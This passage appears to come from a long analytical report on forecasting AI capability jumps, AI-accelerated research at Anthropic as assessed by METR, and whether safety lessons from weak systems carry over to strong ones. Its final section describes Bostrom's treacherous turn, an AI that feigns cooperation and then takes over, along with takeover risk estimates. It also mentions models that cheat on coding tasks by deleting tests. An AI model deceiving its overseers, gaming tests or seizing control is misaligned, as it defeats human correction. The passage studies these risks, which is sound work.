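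Even where the objection holds, smoother measures may not help anyone predict when a jump is coming. Wei and colleagues had examined six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the models' underlying error fell steadily as size increased, even while their scores were still at chance. This showed hidden progress, but it did not let the researchers predict the model size at which scores would rise.

### When only complete success counts

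Even if Schaeffer and his co-authors are right about every reported jump, people who worry about safety still have a problem, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. A thief who gets past all but the last of a bank's defences steals nothing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noting that the measure people care about may itself be discontinuous.

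Consider a task with 100 steps. One mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of one another.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 37,600 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 170 |
| 99% | 37% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.1 |

Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right to complete it. Raising its reliability on each step from 90 to 99 per cent, an increase of only a tenth, makes it complete the task almost 14,000 times as often. If the first model makes a mistake on 10 per cent of steps and each new model halves the error rate, the first five models complete the task 0.003, 0.6, 8, 28 and 53 per cent of the time. A laboratory that gave each model 100 attempts would almost certainly see no success from the first and, more likely than not, none from the second. The third would succeed about eight times.

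The scoring objection suggests a way to get a warning, which is to measure the reliability of single steps. A laboratory that did this would see steady progress and could calculate that a model needs 99.3 per cent reliability on each step for an even chance of completing the task. Anthropic does something similar for biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos describes a test in which models designed RNA sequences, a skill that is necessary for many kinds of attack but not sufficient for any of them. On average, Mythos scored in the top quarter of human specialists, though below the best of them. In a separate trial of complete attack scenarios, every plan that the model or its users produced had critical flaws.

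This kind of warning works only if people know which steps the danger requires. Mistakes in real work are also not independent. A model that finds and fixes its own mistakes can complete a long task even if it is much less reliable at each step, so a model that learned to do this could improve faster than the table shows. The third column matters most for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

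### Forecasting a jump

Snell and colleagues asked whether researchers could predict a jump using only models that still scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models. More examples make it appear in weaker models still. They fine-tuned partly trained models on different amounts of data and fitted this curve to the results:

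score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's average error in predicting text, which falls as training continues. B is roughly the score a model would get by guessing. The score stays at B until L falls below E, the point at which the ability appears, and then climbs at a rate set by A. The researchers measured how E changed with the number of examples, then extrapolated to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

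On four benchmarks where larger models' scores had already jumped, this method located the jump to within 0.1 on the scale of L. In some cases it worked using only models trained with a quarter of the computing power needed for the jump. This would give a developer that quadruples its training computing power every year about a year's notice. The method works only if someone has already named the dangerous ability and collected examples of it, often a few hundred.

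Chance also affects when an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition, using hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, so someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump when only the odds of success had improved. The two groups remained under a continuous score, which counts against the idea that sudden jumps come entirely from how tests are scored.

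They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layer to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, nearly every copy failed. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all 80 scored about as well as guessing or better.

The first successes came at sizes well below those at which most models succeed, so a developer could train many small models and look for a rare success. How much warning this would give depends on the task, and training many large models would cost too much. A company that trains one very large model gets only one draw from the distribution, so if that model lacks a dangerous ability, the next one of the same size may still have it.

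*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links each sudden ability to an attention pattern, meaning a pattern in which earlier words the model draws on as it writes. Larger models learned these patterns sooner and more often. When the researchers copied a learned pattern into an earlier version of a model, the ability appeared before it would have arisen naturally. But a model had to learn the pattern before they could copy it, so the finding is more useful for explaining sudden abilities than for predicting them.

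Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did predict the timing. He trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for a component that lets each token carry information about the one before it. Models need this component before they can continue a repeated sequence. The models gained that ability in almost the same order as they formed the component (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was about 15 per cent of the training run, which would be about two weeks in a three-month run. Howe also built an artificial language in which the component was useful for another reason, and there it raised a false alarm in all ten models that could not acquire the ability. A stricter rule that combined several signs raised no false alarms. These results apply only to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

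A model may also surprise its developer by behaving well in thousands of tests and then doing something dangerous once people have used it millions of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful response. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. Developers can use this method to anticipate failures before a wide release, but the forecasts apply only to the existing model, not to its successor.

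### Abilities that testers fail to find

Sometimes a model already has an ability and testers don't find it. The difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompts, tools or further training is the elicitation gap. (Models that recognise a test and behave differently in it are a separate problem.)

In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. With the standard scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and organises its attempts, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup and Mythos achieved 399-fold. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold. The same model therefore went from just below the 8-hour mark to far above the 40-hour mark when the scaffold changed.

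Testers sometimes widen the gap between what a model can do and what tests show by mistake. Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6, and its conclusions did not change. The company acknowledged more generally that oversights it discovered late had put it at risk of underestimating its models.

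Testers can deliberately set limits that make a model seem less capable than it is. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, normally allows a model 2.5 million tokens per hacking task so that results stay comparable over the years, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. On its longer simulated attacks, AISI allows 100 million tokens and expects that models would do even better with more.

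A model may also give up too soon. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the test's creators, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded less often than the older Opus 4.6. It had often decided early that an attack was impossible and stopped. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought the danger was decreasing.

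A failed test therefore shows only what a model did with one set of tools and one budget. If somebody finds a better scaffold after the model's release, an ability can appear in a system that people are already using, with no new model to trigger more tests. Testers can find such abilities before release by trying as hard to draw them out as a determined attacker would. Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task exposes hidden ability in the current model and, by the method of Snell and colleagues, helps predict what the next model will be able to do.

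### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners for securing important software. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

Anthropic measured general ability by combining hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one score, using a method based on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It fitted one straight line to its best models' scores up to a chosen model and another from that model on. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on the model chosen. The highest figure comes from starting the second line at Opus 4.6, so it is based on two models released two months apart. The error bars are also wide, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos. Anthropic did not know whether the faster pace would continue. It later measured Opus 4.7, which it announced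 nine days after Mythos, and found that it was back on the old trend.

The change in hacking ability was easier to see. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made a formal test from those flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos succeeded far more often than Opus 4.6 on this test and could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

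Independent tests gave similar results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated takeover of a company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos completed 22, an increase of just over a third. But Mythos took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. This is the same effect as in the 100-step example. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. Neither network had active defenders, so the results don't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

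Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure the ability to exploit known flaws. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos was better than earlier models at discovering flaws. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than previous tools.

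Trend forecasts had not predicted a gain this large. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. How far Mythos exceeded them is uncertain because, even with the token limit, it succeeded every time on all six tasks that AISI expected to take a person eight hours or more. Early signs during training gave Anthropic some private warning and led it to carry out a 24-hour safety review before allowing wide internal use of an early version on 24 February. The public heard about the model six weeks later.

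The staged release gave Anthropic's partners about nine weeks to search their own software for flaws before Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that much of the increase may reflect spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The delay also gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 can refuse certain requests or pass them to a less capable model.

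A company that holds back its model can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until somebody else releases an equal model. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 by early June. GPT-5.5's hacking abilities were very close to those of an early version of Mythos, though well short of the version that Anthropic gave its partners. If GPT-5.5 had matched that later version, Anthropic's restrictions would have protected very little.

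### Jump or trend

The strongest evidence for a jump is in exploit development. On ExploitGym, Mythos succeeded 157 times, while earlier Claude models each succeeded fewer than 15 times. Epoch AI's interval makes it unlikely that Mythos was exactly on trend in this area. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by its researchers, which would explain why extrapolating from earlier models did not predict them.

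On the other reading, Mythos was the next step in a fast trend, helped by greater scale. OpenAI's models improved more gradually on the same test, from 54 successes for GPT-5.4 to 120 for GPT-5.5, so the change looks less abrupt across the industry than within Anthropic. Some observers suspect that Anthropic trained a larger model than usual, and AISI's results show that more computing during a task also improves performance a good deal. *How good is Mythos?* finds that some of the evidence fits both a model exactly on trend and one several months ahead.

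I think Mythos was a real jump in exploiting flaws and probably a smaller one, if any, in finding them. A seven-month jump would shorten the 17-month lead time in the earlier example to 10 months. If Mythos merely followed the trend, that isn't very reassuring either, because the trend had a doubling time of less than five months.

A weaker form of the ability appeared first. Opus 4.6 successfully attacked Firefox twice and got partway through AISI's network in some runs, the kind of rare success that comes before a steep rise. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and was using an early version of Mythos widely inside the company 19 days later. Anyone who had waited for Opus 4.6 to show signs of danger would have had less than three weeks before the more dangerous model was in use.

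## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The faster AI capabilities grow, the less time a warning sign gives people to respond, and AI may now be speeding up that growth by helping to build its successors. If it helps enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, and whatever people learned beforehand would come from a much slower period. For years, discussion of this possibility rested almost entirely on argument. In 2026, economists set out the conditions for such an acceleration, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether one had begun.

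### How the feedback loop works

A company can improve its next model by training it with more computing power or by finding algorithms that get more ability out of the same computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 a year.

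Until recently people did nearly all of this research. If AI does part of it, a better algorithm makes the next model more capable, and that model does more of the research, so the next algorithm comes sooner. AI can also be copied. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

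Diminishing returns work against a speed-up, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The limited supply of computing power does too. Most ideas about training need to be tested on real hardware, so even a million tireless researchers would have to wait to run their experiments if they shared one data centre.

Cunningham and colleagues weigh the loop against these forces with one condition. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating, without any more people or computers, if

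ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much computing power to reach. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is AI capability. The elasticity ε(Y, X) is the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1 per cent and other inputs stay the same.

The term ε(Ȧ, A) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, which is why those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate. The product after it, of ε(C, A) and ε(Ȧ, C), is AI's contribution. ε(C, A) is how much capability rises with better algorithms, and ε(Ȧ, C) is how much discovery speeds up with higher capability.

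The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of A is Ȧ divided by A. If a 1 per cent rise in A raises Ȧ by more than 1 per cent, the growth rate increases. If it raises Ȧ by less, growth slows and the process dies out.

Some invented numbers show how sensitive this is. If ε(Ȧ, A) is 0.4, ε(Ȧ, C) is 1 and ε(C, A) is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 7 per cent longer than the last. If AI becomes more useful in research and ε(Ȧ, C) rises to 1.6, the total is 1.2, and each doubling is 13 per cent shorter than the last. A total of about 1.3 would make each doubling 20 per cent shorter than the last.

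The elasticities can also fall. AI that writes excellent code but has poor judgment about what to try would leave human researchers as the bottleneck. A shortage of data, or of computers for experiments, could also be a bottleneck. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, but under the condition this doesn't necessarily follow. Even fully automated research could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

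Cunningham and colleagues put real figures into their model, using Epoch AI's capabilities index to measure AI. By their rough calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by around 9 per cent. The loop was too weak to sustain itself, but the evidence suggested that it was getting stronger. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists, called the effect of AI's capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

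Even if AI's speedup of its own development is too weak to sustain itself, it can still shorten the time people have to prepare. If AI doubles the pace of progress for two years before running into a shortage of computers, four years' worth of progress happens in two. According to a May review by METR (2026), Anthropic's February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but didn't consider how much AI might accelerate research before automating it completely.

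### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

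No outside group is known to have seen more of an AI company's research than METR has. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one among the material it received. However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

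METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

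That interval assumes METR chose the right way to analyse the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from rating its newer models more accurately. Or rivals may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

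Reasoning models could instead explain part of the later rise if companies learned to train them much better after October 2025. Epoch AI attributes an earlier acceleration to these models, but they arrived during METR's baseline period, so any boost they gave then would make the later rise look smaller. Epoch AI also found that several other curves fitted each of its measures well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

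METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. The cause matters more for the future than the 1.9 figure does, because a better training method found by people might give a single burst of progress, whereas help from AI should grow as AI improves.

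It is also the part outsiders can check least, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with so much of the acceleration. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading, the scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible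 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster researchers may be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that their speed-up would be about ten times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

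The calculation starts from effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain in effective compute between two models as how many times more computing power the developer would have needed to get the same improvement with the older algorithms. Researchers contribute the algorithmic part of this gain. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

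Researchers also need computers for their experiments to produce better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, and that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. On these assumptions, labour has to be four times as productive to double the pace of discovery with the same computers, and nine times as productive to triple it.

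Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Hiring and growing computing budgets made up for this at the old pace, but hiring has not sped up, so AI has to provide more and more extra labour just to keep progress at double speed. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up may have reached about tenfold. That means each researcher gets ten days' work done in one day, which is much more than a team of ten would get done in that day.

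All but the last step can be written as

speed-up of researchers = (1 + (R − 1) / s)^(1/w)

where R is the overall speed-up due to AI, s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and w is the weight of labour in finding them. With R at 2 and both s and w at one half, the answer is 9. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change to the assumptions | Speed-up of researchers |
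|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| AI causes only 80% of the doubling | 6.8 |
| Algorithms provide two thirds of normal progress | 6.3 |
| Labour has a weight of two thirds | 5.2 |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 27 |
| Progress is 1.4 times as fast, with AI causing 80% of the gain | 2.7 |

The measured acceleration makes the biggest difference on the low side. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is right, researchers may be working less than three times as fast, and ideas will run out more slowly too. The weight of labour matters nearly as much. If experiments depend heavily on computing power, doubling progress takes an enormous speed-up in labour, and at some point a doubling is more likely to come from something other than AI labour. The square-root rule also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computers to some extent. If it can't, no speed-up of researchers would be enough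 to double progress.

Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, had worked in the opposite direction in July, starting with the amount of code people write. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that their output is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The estimate hardly changes if coding can replace other work more or less easily than he assumes.

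The evidence is weaker on the quality of the code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for similar tasks when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, its researchers were working only about twice as fast. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on a speedup of about 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

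Kwa also thought that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast for research as a whole to double its pace. His figure is lower than Cotra's mainly because it covers only research, not the combined growth of algorithms and training compute, and partly because he gave labour a slightly larger weight. The larger gap is between his 2.5 for the spring and her ten for the autumn. One of these estimates is far off unless AI improved very quickly over the summer or helps a great deal with work other than coding, which Kwa's estimate leaves out.

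Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly, because people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do and much worse tools. METR's May review found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because it included too few people.

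Another Anthropic figure measures the share of work AI does rather than how fast people feel they are working. By the company's count, AI was completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. GovAI cites this as evidence of rapid automation, and the trend is startling, but it is weaker evidence about speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the old work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). A much larger speed-up would have to come mainly from AI's help with work that people still direct closely, or from a further rise in the share since August.

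### Why the public record shows less

If AI were making researchers many times faster, one might expect to see many more public discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery in three areas, using every data series its researchers could find.

Disclosures of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Curl went from 9 to 36 by late June. Mathematics had probably accelerated too. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year, but METR considered this weak evidence.

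The third area, optimisation, is much closer to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration there. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of its gains came from AI. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI contributed five improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest with an image classifier, an AI system set the record, beating the previous one by about 23 per cent, but people had made similar gains before.

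METR called this somewhat of a puzzle. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws and much less on chess programs. Another is that an AI company that finds a better training algorithm has good reason to keep it secret. At least one company also limits how much its public models will help with building advanced AI. These explanations are plausible, and if they are right, outsiders who wait for public discoveries to speed up may be watching the places where the effect would appear last.

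Ramez Naam's objection is stronger because it uses figures from inside the companies. The gap he found at OpenAI between the benchmark trend and real work widened between June and October 2026, overlapping with the months when METR found doubled progress at Anthropic. The findings concern different companies, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Anthropic's index is made of benchmarks, and much of METR's other evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. If Naam is right, part of the acceleration may be in benchmark scores and not in what AI can do for people.

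Whether that is reassuring depends on the kind of ability the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as those used to optimise AI training, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Training runs and code are comparatively easy to score, so AI could become very good at improving AI while remaining mediocre at most office work, and Naam's figures would look much the same. Alternatively, AI might optimise whatever it can score but have little effect on the judgments that steer research, in which case the loop would stall.

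*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives a more general reason for doubt, arguing that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that practice requires slow contact with the real world. A company could automate its research completely and still need to deploy AI widely, over a long time and at great expense, before the AI became superhuman across the board. This would strongly support the experiment-first stance, because people could watch for trouble as AI learned each new job. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview recorded in November, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's opposing view that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it.

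### How far apart the forecasts are

The 2026 forecasts differ by decades, although they also concern different events. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports the odds METR's staff gave to an intelligence explosion starting that year. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The remaining forecasts in the table date from November, after METR's assessment.

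| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff, in The Star | An intelligence explosion starts in 2026 | From under 1% to about 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century |
| Benjamin Todd, in Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027, by extrapolation |
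| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, by naive extrapolation if acceleration compounds |
| Christiano, in Patel | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | About one in three |

Christiano's forecast is the most striking, because in 2018 he was the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff. In the interview he says there is "a reasonable chance" that within a year developers will build AI much better than people at almost everything. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go at full speed and take no precautions that would slow them much. He runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen.

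He also says that risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails", so people might not respond in time. He worries too that slowing down during an explosion would be painful, because somebody could steal a powerful system, or the methods for building it, while its developer held it back. According to Patel's summary, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the proposal more broadly, as a pause until both security and alignment are ready.

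The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model from the group, which also wrote *AI 2027*. This was in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. But eleven months later, METR reported that AI was probably responsible for most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, with people still directing the research. On 1 December, the group's Eli Lifland (2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

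The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates, but that is not a reason to dismiss it. Its milestone is very demanding, since it would be delayed if AI lagged behind good professionals in even one mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered before METR's assessment appeared. But the different definition can't explain the whole gap. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, by late 2027, of a superintelligence that would easily pass the panel's test, or come close.

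More data may not settle the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who believes that experiments are the bottleneck can read a year of fast progress as a burst that will soon run into a shortage of computers, while someone who believes that labour is the bottleneck will read it as the start of an explosion. The report therefore says that it may be hard to detect an extreme scenario in advance, or to rule one out. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so sceptics have little to examine.

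### Lead time when the pace changes

People usually learn late that the pace of progress has changed. METR published its estimate of an acceleration in November 2026, about a year after the acceleration began, around October 2025. The delay arose because one good model can be a lucky result, and it takes several to establish a trend. Estimates that average over a longer period, such as the 9 per cent figure from Cunningham and colleagues, take even longer to show that a feedback loop is getting stronger.

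Safety research also goes out of date faster. Suppose a laboratory spends six months studying how a model behaves when its prompts suggest that nobody is watching. At the old pace of progress, the best model would be six months ahead of the one studied by the time the results came out, but at double the pace it would be ahead by what used to be a year's progress. People might then learn less from an equally careful study about the system they have to deal with.

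AI could speed up the response too. According to Patel, Christiano hopes AI systems will solve alignment during the intelligence explosion. Even with such help, Lifland does not think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Faster research would also do little to speed up a parliament or a treaty negotiation.

The remaining option is to slow how quickly AI capabilities grow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), before METR finished its work. He wrote that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer.

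A plan that assumes a constant pace can fail even if every measurement behind it is right. Suppose again that a danger arrives at a time horizon of 160 hours and the response takes 12 months. If horizons double every four months, people can safely wait to start until the horizon reaches 20 hours. But if AI research speeds up six months into the response and horizons begin to double every two months, the danger arrives after nine months and the response is three months late. To be ready in time, people would have had to start three months earlier, when the horizon was about 12 hours and, judging by the trend, they could still wait.

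## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

People who prepare early have to learn from systems weaker than the one they are preparing for. Two of the five conditions for waiting safely depend on how much this gap in capability matters: early failures have to be survivable, and lessons from weak systems have to hold for strong ones. The best-known reason to doubt both is the critical first try, the first use of an AI that can stop people from correcting it. If that AI has the wrong goals, nobody can fix it and try again.

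### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes how careful people could wrongly conclude from weaker systems that stronger ones are safe. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgment. Smarter software then causes fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Years of statistics support them, while those who predicted disaster have been wrong every time. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a closed environment, where it cooperates better the more intelligent it gets, so they release it and it takes over.

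Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. A weak AI with the wrong goals does best by cooperating, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to defeat them, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. The people in this scenario do pay attention to the evidence, and the trend they rely on is real and holds for every system anyone has observed.

An AI could behave well while it is weak and cause harm once it is stronger without a long period of deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years the only way it can do this is to give good answers and earn money, so it does both. Then it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal hasn't changed, and honesty tests in the early years would have found nothing because it wasn't hiding anything.

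Today's models don't look much like an AI that has been biding its time from the start. They cheat on programming tasks, sometimes by deleting the tests they were supposed to pass, and people catch them. An AI that was biding its time would have been more careful. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, answers that the first models able to plot against their testers will be bad at it, and that some observers will conclude too soon that such plotting is harmless.

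### The argument in steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, based much of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the gap between "before" and "after". Their argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Before some point, people can stop or change any AI that resists them. After it, an AI that resisted would win.
2. Passing that point can change how an AI behaves, because it has options that would have failed before.
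3. People cannot fully test the later situation in advance. A real chance to take over is hard to fake.
4. Good behaviour before the point therefore doesn't establish good behaviour after it.
5. A failure after the point is permanent, so nobody can learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare judging stronger AI systems by tests on weaker ones to making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. He knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. If he behaves well, that shows how he acts under those conditions, which would no longer hold if he ruled the country.

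The first step implies that every failure before the point is survivable, at least in the sense that people keep control. The second condition for waiting therefore holds only if the first serious failure happens before the point.

The fourth step is easy to overstate. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question posted on a forum, quotes Paul Christiano as agreeing that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreeing that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures before then. A rocket engineer also gets only one launch, but can learn from years of relevant tests beforehand.

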